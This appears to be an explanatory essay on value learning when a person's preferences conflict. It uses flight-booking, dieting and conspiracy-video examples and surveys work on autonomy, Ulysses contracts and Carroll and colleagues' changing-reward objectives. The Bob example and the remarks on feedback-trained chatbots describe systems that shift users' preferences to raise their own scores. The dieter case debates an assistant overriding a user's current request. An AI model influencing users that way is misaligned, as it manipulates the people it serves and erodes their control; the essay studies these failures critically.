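# What a value learner should output when a person's preferences conflict

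## Conflicting preferences and the things a value learner can hand over

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to work out what people want, so that nobody has to spell it out beforehand. The goal of chess fits in a sentence, but few people could write down everything that matters to them in a job or even a plane ticket, and a system will optimise a badly written goal as hard as a good one. A value learner infers a person's preferences from their choices, words or ratings, so that it or another system can act on the person's behalf. Either way, its output is whatever it passes to the system or component that acts next.

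The usual output is a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) defines it over trajectories, or whole courses of events, since people care how they get somewhere as well as where they end up. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each of a few features of the outcome by a weight and adds up the results. If a traveller's weights are −1 per dollar spent and −5 per hour travelled, saving an hour is worth five dollars to her.

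To get from behaviour to weights, the learner needs an assumption about how wants turn into behaviour. The standard one, Boltzmann rationality, has people choosing well but not perfectly:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of that choice)

The number β measures how reliable the person is. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes to pick the best option nearly every time. The learner uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of reward functions that made the observed choice likely and lower the probability of the others. When β is very large, this rules out any reward function on which another available option would have been better.

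Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of behaviour can be treated as choices among alternatives. A demonstration, the kind of evidence used in inverse reinforcement learning, is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated. A spoken instruction is a choice among the things she might have said, each standing for the trajectories that would satisfy it. Switching off a robot is also a choice, because she could have let it continue. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats numerical ratings in the same way. All of this work treats everything a person does as evidence about a single reward function.

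### Alice and the four flights

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives a small example that challenges this assumption. An assistant has to book one of four flights for its owner, Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheaper ones. A learner that relies on her words infers weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour (the time reward), while one that relies on her purchases infers −9 per dollar and −1 per hour (the thrift reward).

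| Flight | Price | Duration | Time reward | Thrift reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 9h | −82 | −18 |
| B | $2 | 5h | −47 | −23 |
| C | $6 | 2h | −24 | −56 |
| D | $9 | 1h | −18 | −82 |

The two rewards rank the flights in opposite orders. This is a preference conflict, meaning that one person's choices, statements or standards rank the same options in opposite ways.

The weights amount to a price for Alice's time. An hour is worth nine dollars to her under the time reward and about eleven cents under the thrift reward. Neither source of evidence suggested the prices in between, but B is the best buy if an hour is worth between $0.25 and $1.33, and C is the best if it is worth between $1.33 and $3. Any of the four flights could therefore be the right one, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues think it sensible for the assistant to keep considering all four and check with Alice before it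 books.

Applying Bayes' rule to Alice's conflicting choices can produce certainty that nothing about her warrants. Suppose β is 1, the time and thrift rewards are the only candidates, and they start out equally probable. Suppose also that Alice's statement counts as a choice of D and each past purchase as a choice of A. If the time reward were the true one, she would buy A about once in 10^28 trips; if the thrift reward were true, she would ask for D about as rarely. One statement and one purchase therefore nearly cancel, but a second cheap ticket moves the odds to something like 10^28 to one in favour of thrift. The odds are this extreme because, under either reward, the model makes one of her two choices almost impossible. A smaller β makes the shift less extreme, but purchases still outweigh statements because people buy tickets more often than they explain their preferences.

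### Where the contradiction comes from

The simplest explanation for a conflict is that the person misstated what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which they never thought to rule out. In an experiment from the same paper, 267 people chose between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them later. An agent working from the choices predicted 74% of their later decisions, and one working from the instructions predicted 71%. The gap nearly closed when an AI wrote the instructions instead, so most of it seems to have come from people's difficulty putting their preferences into words.

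A person's choices can also be poor evidence of their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who sets out for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed and settles for a vegetarian cafe. An observer learns very little from this about how much he likes the cafe. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a person already acts more or less optimally, but someone still learning how to get what they want will choose badly at first, even if what they want never changes.

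Sometimes a person's stated priorities and ratings also seem to conflict because the qualities were measured badly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 language models. If someone gave a quality high priority, they tended to prefer the models that other people saw as having more of it. Measuring the same quality with textual proxies showed no such link. An analyst with only the proxies would have wrongly concluded that these people's stated priorities had nothing to do with their ratings.

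Temptation is different because the person may know perfectly well what they are doing. Evans and colleagues model it with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is only 55. If the same choice is between day 30 and day 31, they prefer to wait, since 110/32 is a little more than 100/31, but they switch when day 30 arrives. In the paper's example, a walker heading for the vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop and goes in. Over three outings the walker picks donuts twice and the cafe once, yet under a model that allows for temptation, the probability that they prefer the cafe is still 0.59. Of 50 human judges, 54% agreed. That near-even split is weak support for the cafe, but it does undercut the idea that people value most what they choose most often.

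People also change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same six pairs in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to an identical pair changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and changed more often when the considerations favored different patients. Some participants had moved to simpler ways of deciding, while others just seemed erratic. If someone changed their answer after further thought, the old answer is out of date, but if they were tired, the new answer is the less reliable one. Keswani and colleagues concede that choice data are poor at showing which happened.

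None of this covers a person who sincerely holds two values and can't satisfy both. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the example of a trolley that will hit either a thousand strangers or the respondent's mother. The respondent may sincerely want both to save as many people as possible and to protect their family, and neither conviction is a mistake or a passing mood. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a less dramatic choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If a survey requires respondents to choose, their answers may be arbitrary, and the data won't show the conflict.

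Finally, the person may not have a preference yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values rather than looking them up. If a first-year medical student is asked whether she would rather be a surgeon or a psychiatrist, she will probably pick one, but she might pick the other next week because she hasn't formed a preference. Standard decision theory assumes settled values, so it doesn't cover people like her. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend it to people who are unsure of their own values and prove that, under broad conditions, refining those values before choosing has positive expected utility.

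Any of these could explain Alice's record. Perhaps she said "shortest" when she meant "no overnight layover". Perhaps she wants speed but balks whenever she sees the price. She may have started a better-paid job last month. She may care about both her savings and her evenings at home, without having settled how much of one she would give up for the other. Or this may be the first trip on which time has mattered, and she hasn't thought about it. The assistant sees the same statement and receipts in every case, and it often can't tell a bias from a preference by choices alone. Even a learner that knew the cause would have to decide what to do about it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats whether stated or revealed preferences should take priority as an open question.

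### Unknown and indeterminate preferences

In some of these stories the assistant doesn't know what Alice prefers, while in others there is no fact about what she prefers, or not yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sorts gaps in a person's preferences by how many ways there are to fill them. If there is exactly one, the person already has a complete preference, which observation or introspection can reveal. If there are several, it is undetermined which preference the person will end up with. If there are none, it is because the person can't weigh the advantages against each other. The entry's examples of this last kind are comparing the death of one friend with the death of two acquaintances, and the destruction of the pyramids with the extinction of the giant panda.

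A preference is indeterminate when there is no fact yet about which option the person prefers, either because several answers remain open or because the person can find none. If only one answer is possible, the preference is unknown rather than indeterminate.

A person whose preferences conflict may have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If Alice were indifferent between flights A and D, taking a dollar off D would settle the choice. But if she cares about both her savings and her evenings, and has no rate for trading one against the other, a dollar off D may not settle it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and they cite experiments that find incomplete preferences in real people. Flanigan and Si distinguish the two cases by the person's reasons. Someone choosing whether a trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has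 little reason to spare either, while someone choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers has strong reasons to spare both.

If a value learner assigns probability 0.5 to the time reward, it assumes that Alice has a rate of exchange that the evidence hasn't yet revealed, and more evidence should change the probability. If she has no such rate, the 0.5 doesn't estimate anything, and further evidence mostly records what she did when she had to choose. People often have to choose before they have finished judging, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls "decisional inescapability". An undecided traveller still buys a ticket, and her receipt doesn't show that she was undecided.

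Common methods of collecting data make this worse. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), developers generally align AI systems using comparisons in which people must pick one of two options and cannot say that the two are incomparable. A fully rational person can look irrational when forced to choose this way.

A learner could treat indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty about what the person prefers, and for a single booking that is probably harmless. It matters more once the learner starts asking questions, because a question may help create the answer when the person has no settled preference for it to reveal.

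### Six outputs, and the step from output to action

Faced with Alice's record, a value learner could hand over any of six things.

1. One reward function, which might be the time reward, the thrift reward or a blend of the two.
2. A candidate set, containing all the reward functions the learner has not ruled out, with no probabilities attached.
3. A probability distribution over reward functions, combined with deferring, which means leaving the decision, or a veto over it, to Alice.
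4. A question for Alice, picked so that her answer will help with the choice.
5. A plan that keeps options open, such as reserving a seat that she can still cancel.
6. The preferences Alice would endorse after informed and unhurried thought, which may match neither her words nor her receipts.

Not every output determines which flight the assistant should book. A single reward function nearly does, since the obvious choice is the flight that scores highest. A distribution over rewards doesn't until someone adds a rule for acting on it. Suppose the learner splits its probability evenly between the time and thrift rewards. One rule is to book the flight with the best average score, which is B at −35, although neither reward ranks B first. Another is to draw one of the two rewards at random and follow it, which gives A or D but never B. Because the same distribution can lead to different flights,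 Krasheninnikov and colleagues judge a distribution by what an agent will go on to do with it. A candidate set gives even less guidance, because it has no probabilities to average with. If it contains only the time and thrift rewards, A and D are each best under one of them.

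## What it means to respect autonomy and to freeze a conflict

Suppose the assistant books flight A, the nine-hour one, because Alice has usually bought cheap tickets. She could complain that the assistant made a decision that was hers to make, which is a complaint about autonomy. She could also complain that the assistant will book every future trip as if she were thrifty, even if she stops caring about the money. This second complaint is about lock-in, the entrenchment of the preferences a person had when someone measured them, so that later changes of mind have no effect or never happen.

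Each of the six outputs has to answer both complaints, and answering one can make the other worse. If Alice says "always take the cheapest and never ask me again", an assistant that obeys does what she chose, but it also ensures that it won't find out if she changes her mind.

### Three accounts of autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as governing oneself by considerations and desires that are one's own rather than simply imposed by others. This requires some competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and any plausible definition must count most adults as competent enough. It also requires authenticity, meaning that the desires a person acts on must in some sense be her own. Much of the disagreement about autonomy is over what makes a desire one's own.

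*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that shows the disagreement. A woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget those instructions and help her order fast food. Should the assistant do what she now asks?

On the simplest account, respecting the dieter's autonomy means letting her present choice stand. A well-known version comes from Beauchamp and Childress's textbook on medical ethics. As Walker (2014) summarises it in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, a normal adult chooses autonomously if she acts intentionally, understands what she is doing, and no internal or external influence determines her action. The dieter means to order a burger and knows what is in it. Unless her craving is strong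 enough to determine her action, the order is autonomous and the assistant should place it.

On this account, it doesn't matter that the burger is bad for her. John Stuart Mill thought a sensible person's way of arranging his life was the best one for him "because it is his own mode", whatever its other merits. Radoilska (2012), in *Autonomy and Ulysses Arrangements*, uses the line to explain why anyone would protect choices they consider foolish. Protecting only admirable choices would achieve almost nothing, since hardly anyone tries to stop those.

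But the dieter's original instruction was intentional and well informed too. The only reason to favour the burger is that she is asking for it now. Walker thinks it is a mistake to focus on single choices, and that medical ethics should respect the autonomous person and look at how her will governs itself.

In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Gerald Dworkin holds that a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him and assimilates them to himself. Harry Frankfurt similarly asks whether the person wants a given desire to move her. Both rely on meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, such as wishing not to want cigarettes. If the dieter wishes she didn't want fast food, her order isn't autonomous on this view, and the assistant may respect her better by refusing it.

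But "identify" can mean either recognising a desire as part of oneself or approving of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Recognition is too weak a test, because an addict can recognise an addiction. Approval looks too strong, because people dislike plenty of traits that are authentically theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later dropped the requirement of identification and asked, among other things, for the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. A dieter who can ask herself that before ordering has this capacity whichever dinner she chooses, so the revised account comes much closer to letting her order stand.

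Accounts of this kind have particular trouble with divided people. Suppose the dieter wishes she didn't crave burgers and also wishes she could stop fretting about her health and enjoy her food. Her higher-order desires now conflict too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* sets out the general objection that if a desire needs endorsement from a higher one, the higher one seems to need endorsement as well, and so on without end. Frankfurt replies that the series stops at a commitment the person makes wholeheartedly, with no reason to go on deliberating. The dieter has no such commitment, but some critics of Frankfurt don't think she needs one. Edwina Barvosa-Carter regards ambivalence as an inescapable part of much decision-making, especially for mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. If that is right, a person can be divided and autonomous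 at once, and an assistant isn't generally entitled to resolve her ambivalence for her.

A hypnotist could also implant the endorsement along with the desire. John Christman therefore makes autonomy depend on how the desire arose. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) argues that it isn't enough for a person's desires to fit together, since someone could manipulate a whole life coherently. Mele (1993) quotes Christman's conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Either the person attended to the development of the desire and didn't resist it, or she wouldn't have resisted it had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

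On this account, whether the dieter's desire for a burger is autonomous depends on facts that no order history contains. If her taste for fast food goes back to Friday dinners with her father, she may not object to how she acquired it. If it comes from months of advertisements that reached her whenever she was tired, she might well object once she noticed. Her wish to diet has to meet the same conditions, and it may not if it began with someone shaming her about her weight. Both desires could meet Christman's conditions, which then wouldn't determine which dinner to order.

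In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) concedes two problems with his account. What a person would have done on reflection can depend on irrelevant accidents, and her attitude to a desire can differ from her attitude to its history. For example, she might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the teacher who taught her. Christman has since proposed replacing identification with a condition of non-alienation. Quante (2013) criticises this change in *Autonomous by Default*.

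Which of these accounts a value learner adopts determines what evidence it has to collect. If present choices settle the matter, it needs little more than the person's latest request. Dworkin's original test also requires knowing how she feels about her own desires, and Christman's requires knowing where they came from, including whether the assistant influenced them. People also argue about whose choices are autonomous. *Disputing Autonomy* argues that some theorists, including Frankfurt and Dworkin, have trouble making sense of these disputes because they treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter when it is a practical one. The dieter, for example, may dispute the assistant's view that her craving isn't really hers. If the assistant treats her objection as more evidence of the craving, she has no way to win the argument.

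### Ulysses contracts

The dieter's original request is a Ulysses contract, in which a person binds herself now against something she expects to want later. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugged his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast. Radoilska points out that the ropes let him hear the song and survive, when otherwise he would have had to miss it or die. Her everyday example is someone who dislikes how little she does at weekends and buys a cinema ticket on Tuesday so that she will have a reason to go out on Saturday. If she keeps this up, she has some influence over the kind of person she becomes. Radoilska treats such cases as central examples of self-determination, because binding oneself is part of carrying out any plan that takes time.

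The standard objection is that the contract lets an earlier self rule a later one. The dieter wasn't hungry when she wrote her rule, but she is when she has to follow it. Ronald Dworkin, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, takes up a harder case, in which a competent person wants to control how others will treat her once she has dementia. Calling this autonomy rather than paternalism assumes that she and the later patient are the same person, with competing interests. The dieter is clearly the same person throughout, but she is still competent when she orders the burger, so there is less excuse for overruling her than for overruling the patient.

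Whether the assistant should refuse the dieter's order depends largely on what the contract was for. If she orders because she has a craving, she foresaw this, and refusing is what she asked for. If she orders because her doctor has given her the all-clear, or because she has decided that she would rather enjoy her food and accept the risk, refusing no longer serves her purpose. Her rule covered all future requests indefinitely, whereas Ulysses needed his ropes to hold only until the ship was out of earshot. A rule that she could cancel with a day's notice would work better, because a change of mind tends to outlast a craving. The assistant also wouldn't have to guess which of the two had prompted her order.

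### Two ways to freeze a conflict

A learner can freeze a conflict by entrenching one side of it. Suppose the assistant has settled on the thrift reward and now shows Alice only flight A, so she buys it. If the learner takes into account that she had no alternative, it learns nothing from the purchase, because she would have bought A under either reward. But if it records the purchase as a choice among all four flights, the model from the earlier example raises the odds in favour of thrift by another factor of about 10^28, even though the assistant caused the purchase by showing her only A. Alice may also get used to slow flights and stop thinking about fast ones, so that her preferences come to match the thrift reward.

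The other fault is to treat the conflict itself as the person's settled view. An assistant that sees the dieter alternate between salads and burgers could conclude that she likes variety and plan salad until Thursday and burgers from Friday. This plan fits her record perfectly, but she wanted to stick to the diet and managed it half the time. An assistant would make the same mistake with Alice if it kept booking flight B, the best on average under the two rewards, after she had decided that time matters more.

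A good output does not have to resolve the conflict. Someone torn between two sincere values may stay torn for life, and an assistant that presses her to resolve the conflict will probably entrench whichever side is easier to satisfy. A better test is whether the assistant would change its behaviour if she later made a decision, including a decision to live with the conflict, and whether its behaviour until then makes such a decision harder to reach.

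### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues put the problem into mathematics. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes whatever in the person affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and each one has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule now covers the person as well as the world:

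T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s and θ are the current states, a is the system's action, and s′ and θ′ are the states that follow. An action can therefore change what the person wants as well as what she gets. This model is called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It doesn't specify which of a person's reward functions should be used to judge an event. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

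Their simplest example involves a man called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy videos. In his natural state, Bob scores each showing at −100. One showing makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the videos, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Converted Bob wants the system always to show them, even if he recovers. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

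One might try to settle it by letting Bob judge each moment as he is at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

If doing nothing scores zero, showing Bob n videos in a row scores −100 + 100(n − 1), or 100(n − 2). One video loses 100, two break even, and three or more score above zero. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him at once, although he opposes this at the start. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble this design, because each click reflects what the user wants when he clicks.

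Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the best average reward available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the switch. This holds whether or not the person approves of the change beforehand. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a high score immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it every time.

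One might instead ignore every later state and judge the whole course of events by the reward function Bob had at the start:

U_IR = Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

A system can't raise this score by changing Bob's preferences. If the learner measured Bob in his natural state, the best policy is to leave him alone. If it measured him as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him videos forever and, if he recovers, to convert him again against his current wishes. This is lock-in, and learning a reward model once and then training a system to maximise it has much the same structure. Measuring Bob again from time to time might not help, since once converted he will ask for more videos each time.

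Serving a person's initial preferences can even change him for the worse in his own judgment. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet but will come to dislike the life if he takes it up. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the man he has become scores that life at −10 per step.

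Converted Bob's opinion can't be dismissed just because the videos produced it. If the system were offering physiotherapy, which Bob dreads until he has tried it and is glad of afterwards, the same −100 and +100 would describe a useful service. As Carroll and colleagues note, the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right objective. Christman's question, whether Bob would have resisted the process had he been paying attention to it, is one way to tell the two cases apart, although the piano teacher example shows that it won't always give a clear answer.

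### Eight objectives and a veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when preferences change. The table shows what a system with each objective would do with Bob if he starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each step | Converts him if the plan covers three or more steps | Pays the system to change people |
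| Final reward | The self at the end | Converts him even with a single step | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in what the learner measured |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on his natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, using only policies that don't alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Often allows little besides inaction |
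| Myopic reward | The self at the current step, with no look ahead | Leaves him alone | Chooses clickbait and plans badly |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the self | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All the selves he could become | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward permits the most influence. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chatbots on human feedback resembles it, because people rate a response after reading it, so a response can earn a high rating by persuading the reader. Several of the objectives that protect Bob fail in other cases. For example, under both initial reward and natural shifts reward, the system pushes Derek into poetry, because without it he would go on wanting to be a poet.

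Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid having to say which influences are legitimate. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if every self the person could become expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where any change that helps one self would hurt another. This permits influence, but unlike the other seven objectives, it guarantees that no possible self ends up worse off by its own standards than it would be without the system.

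In effect, every self has a veto, and when the selves really conflict, one of them usually uses it. Natural Bob vetoes the videos. The same happens with Alice's flights if the time reward and the thrift reward stand for two selves she might be. The two rewards rank the flights in opposite orders, so whichever flight she would have bought, the assistant can't move her to another. If she would buy flight B without the assistant, for example, the thrift self would accept only A in its place, and the time self would accept only C or D. The assistant can still find her the same seat on B for $1 instead of $2, which improves the time reward from −47 to −46 and the thrift reward from −23 to −14. The rule allows help that both selves want, but the more they disagree, the less help of that kind is available.

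Inaction can also favor one self over the other. If the dieter would have to order her own food without the assistant, the rule lets the assistant decline to order the burger, since that leaves her no worse off than she would have been without its help. The assistant can't make the burger easier to get, because the self that wants the diet objects, and it can't block her from ordering elsewhere, because the self that wants the burger objects. She gets much of what she originally asked for, but only because the rule's baseline is what would happen without the assistant. Her original instruction was a meta-preference, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no explicit way to express one. They suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another.

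Their concept of a cognitive state also groups passing hunger with changes of heart, because reward learning picks up both. They assume that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how those functions change, which no real system does. They point out that this makes their negative result stronger, since the disagreement remains even with full knowledge. They doubt that there is a definitive notion of the best policy when preferences change, but they note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

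### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD makes alignment trivial, since inaction always passes and the rule would probably recommend it in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues had already called this the rule's main drawback. The practical complaint stands, but Kanwal and Tran's explanation, that inaction leaves the person's reward function unchanged, isn't quite right. In a DR-MDP a person's preferences can shift while the system does nothing, and inaction passes because the rule compares it with itself.

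Their alternative begins from the view that influence is unavoidable, because preferences come in layers (from passing urges to lasting values), change over time, and take shape partly through interaction. They would have a system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how it may change her:

- *Inner coherence* caps the total disagreement between her layers of preference over time.
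- *Reflective endorsement* caps her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, as she judges it at the end.
- *Bounded influence* caps how far and how fast her preferences move away from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to increase, on average, the factual errors that her preferences rest on.
- *Empowerment* has the system keep her future options open when it is unsure what she wants or she is in conflict.

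Bob's case tests these criteria. Reflective endorsement doesn't protect him, because he ends up a conspiracy theorist who is delighted with the videos. Final reward fails for the same reason. Bounded influence does protect him if the cap is tight enough, since a single video changes him completely. Epistemic integrity also protects him if the videos leave him with false beliefs. In the physiotherapy version he may learn nothing false, in which case epistemic integrity allows the therapy, but a tight cap on influence would still forbid it.

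The inner coherence constraint should worry anyone whose preferences conflict. Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the conflict a system may *induce*, but their formula adds up all the disagreement between layers, including any that existed before the system arrived. If Alice is already badly torn, the system could break the limit even by leaving her alone. It could get back under the limit by helping her think the matter through, or by talking her out of caring about her evenings at home. The formula doesn't distinguish between these, so ruling out the second depends entirely on the other constraints.

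It is hard to say how well they would do so, because Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure disagreement, how large each cap should be, and which baseline to use. They admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction, and that intervening may then be necessary to preserve her agency. Somebody still has to decide which changes in a person count as improvements, and Kanwal and Tran want designers to state those decisions openly.

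## Reducing the conflict to a single reward function

A single reward function is the easiest output to act on. It gives every flight a score, so the assistant can always book the highest-scoring one. If the assistant waits for Alice to decide what an hour of her time is worth, she may miss the flight. A reward function also covers options she has never faced. If a train appears on the list, an assistant that only copies her past purchases has no basis for judging it, but one with weights for dollars and hours can score it immediately.

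An agent with one function is also hard to exploit. Suppose the assistant instead followed whichever of Alice's two rewards it happened to consult. Holding a ticket for flight A, it consults the time reward and pays a $1 fee to switch to D, which raises the score from −82 to −19. Then it consults the thrift reward and pays another dollar to switch back, which raises that score from −91 to −36. It now holds the ticket it started with and has lost two dollars, and an airline could repeat this all day. With one function this can't happen, because every swap would have to raise the same score, and a score can't keep rising all the way round a loop. (An agent that merely leaves some options unranked is a different case, since it can refuse the swap that would complete the loop.)

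So there are good reasons to want one function. The trouble is choosing which one, when Alice's words and her receipts support two.

### Averaging the two sides

Averaging the time and thrift rewards equally picks flight B at −35, ahead of C at −40 and of A and D at −50. Now multiply every thrift score by ten. The thrift reward still ranks the flights in the same order, and an assistant that cared only about thrift would still book A. But the sum of the two rewards now favours A as well, at −262 against −277 for B. With the right multiplier, any of the four flights can win:

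| Multiplier on the thrift reward | Flight chosen | Implied worth of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.23 | D | Over $3 |
| 0.23 to 0.70 | C | $1.33 to $3 |
| 0.70 to 7 | B | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| Over 7 | A | Under $0.25 |

Choosing the multiplier therefore means setting a price for Alice's time, and she hasn't settled on one. Equal weights value her hour at $1, so they aren't neutral.

Her choices don't determine the multiplier. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice depends only on β times the reward, so a reward ten times as large with a β one-tenth the size predicts the same behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the same point about rescaling rewards and noise together. This is harmless with only one reward, because its scale doesn't change which option is best, but it matters when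 two rewards are added together.

Choices influenced by both sides of Alice would reveal the scale if she always traded money for time at the same rate, but then one reward would already fit her behaviour and there would be nothing to average. Counting how often each side wins doesn't help either. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. His craving wins every time, which shows how strong it is when he lights up but not how much weight it deserves.

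A designer could put the rewards on a common scale, for instance by rescaling each one so that its worst available flight scores 0 and its best scores 1. For Alice's four flights, this picks B again. But suppose the airline adds a one-hour flight for $20. Nobody should want this flight, because it is worse than D under both rewards. Yet it widens the range of the thrift reward, so each dollar counts for less, and the assistant switches from B to C.

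Alice may have no rate of exchange between her savings and her evenings, a possibility that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think utility functions leave out. If so, a reward function produced by averaging will include a rate that she doesn't have.

### Treating one side as a mistake

The learner wouldn't need a multiplier if it could show that one side of the conflict was a bias. Evans and colleagues try to do this by building the bias into the model of how a person chooses. Their simulated walker picks each action *a* with a probability that depends on its expected utility, and discounts later rewards by their delay *d*:

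P(a) ∝ exp(α × EU_d(a))

EU_d(a) = U(a) / (1 + kd) + the expected utility of what follows, at delay d + 1

U is the utility the walker gets from a step, k sets how steeply the walker discounts, and α plays the same role as β did earlier. The model also depends on what the walker expects to do later. A naive walker assumes that their future self will weigh things as they do now, while a sophisticated one knows that a temptation will grow as they get closer to it. On the way to the vegetarian cafe, the naive walker takes the short route past the donut shop and goes in, while the sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

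The learner inverts this model to infer utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise together, starting from uniform probabilities over each. If the walker sets off towards the cafe but ends up with a donut, the learner infers that the walker is either very erratic or naive. A naive walker must value the cafe more than the donuts, since they headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. When the learner allows for false beliefs, another possible explanation for the long detour is that the walker thought the closed noodle shop was open.

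Evans and colleagues then tested whether people reason the same way. In one experiment, 120 participants saw two outings that suggested a preference for the cafe, then rated explanations of a third. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 31 people explained the short route and 40 the detour without seeing any earlier outings. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model's three most probable kinds of explanation matched theirs. By contrast, a learner that doesn't model temptation infers that the walker who chose donuts twice and the cafe once prefers donuts, and has to treat the cafe visit as noise.

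These results show that the model agrees with human observers, but not that the observers are right. Their guesses couldn't be checked, because the walker was a path on a diagram and had no real preferences. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than other people's guesses.

Even a correct model of the bias may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a hyperbolic discounter who can buy a gym membership (−1), exercise (−16) and later enjoy the benefits (+30). Before she buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she signs up. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so if she is naive she goes home. A learner that knows how she discounts might conclude that she should exercise, since the undiscounted total is 13.

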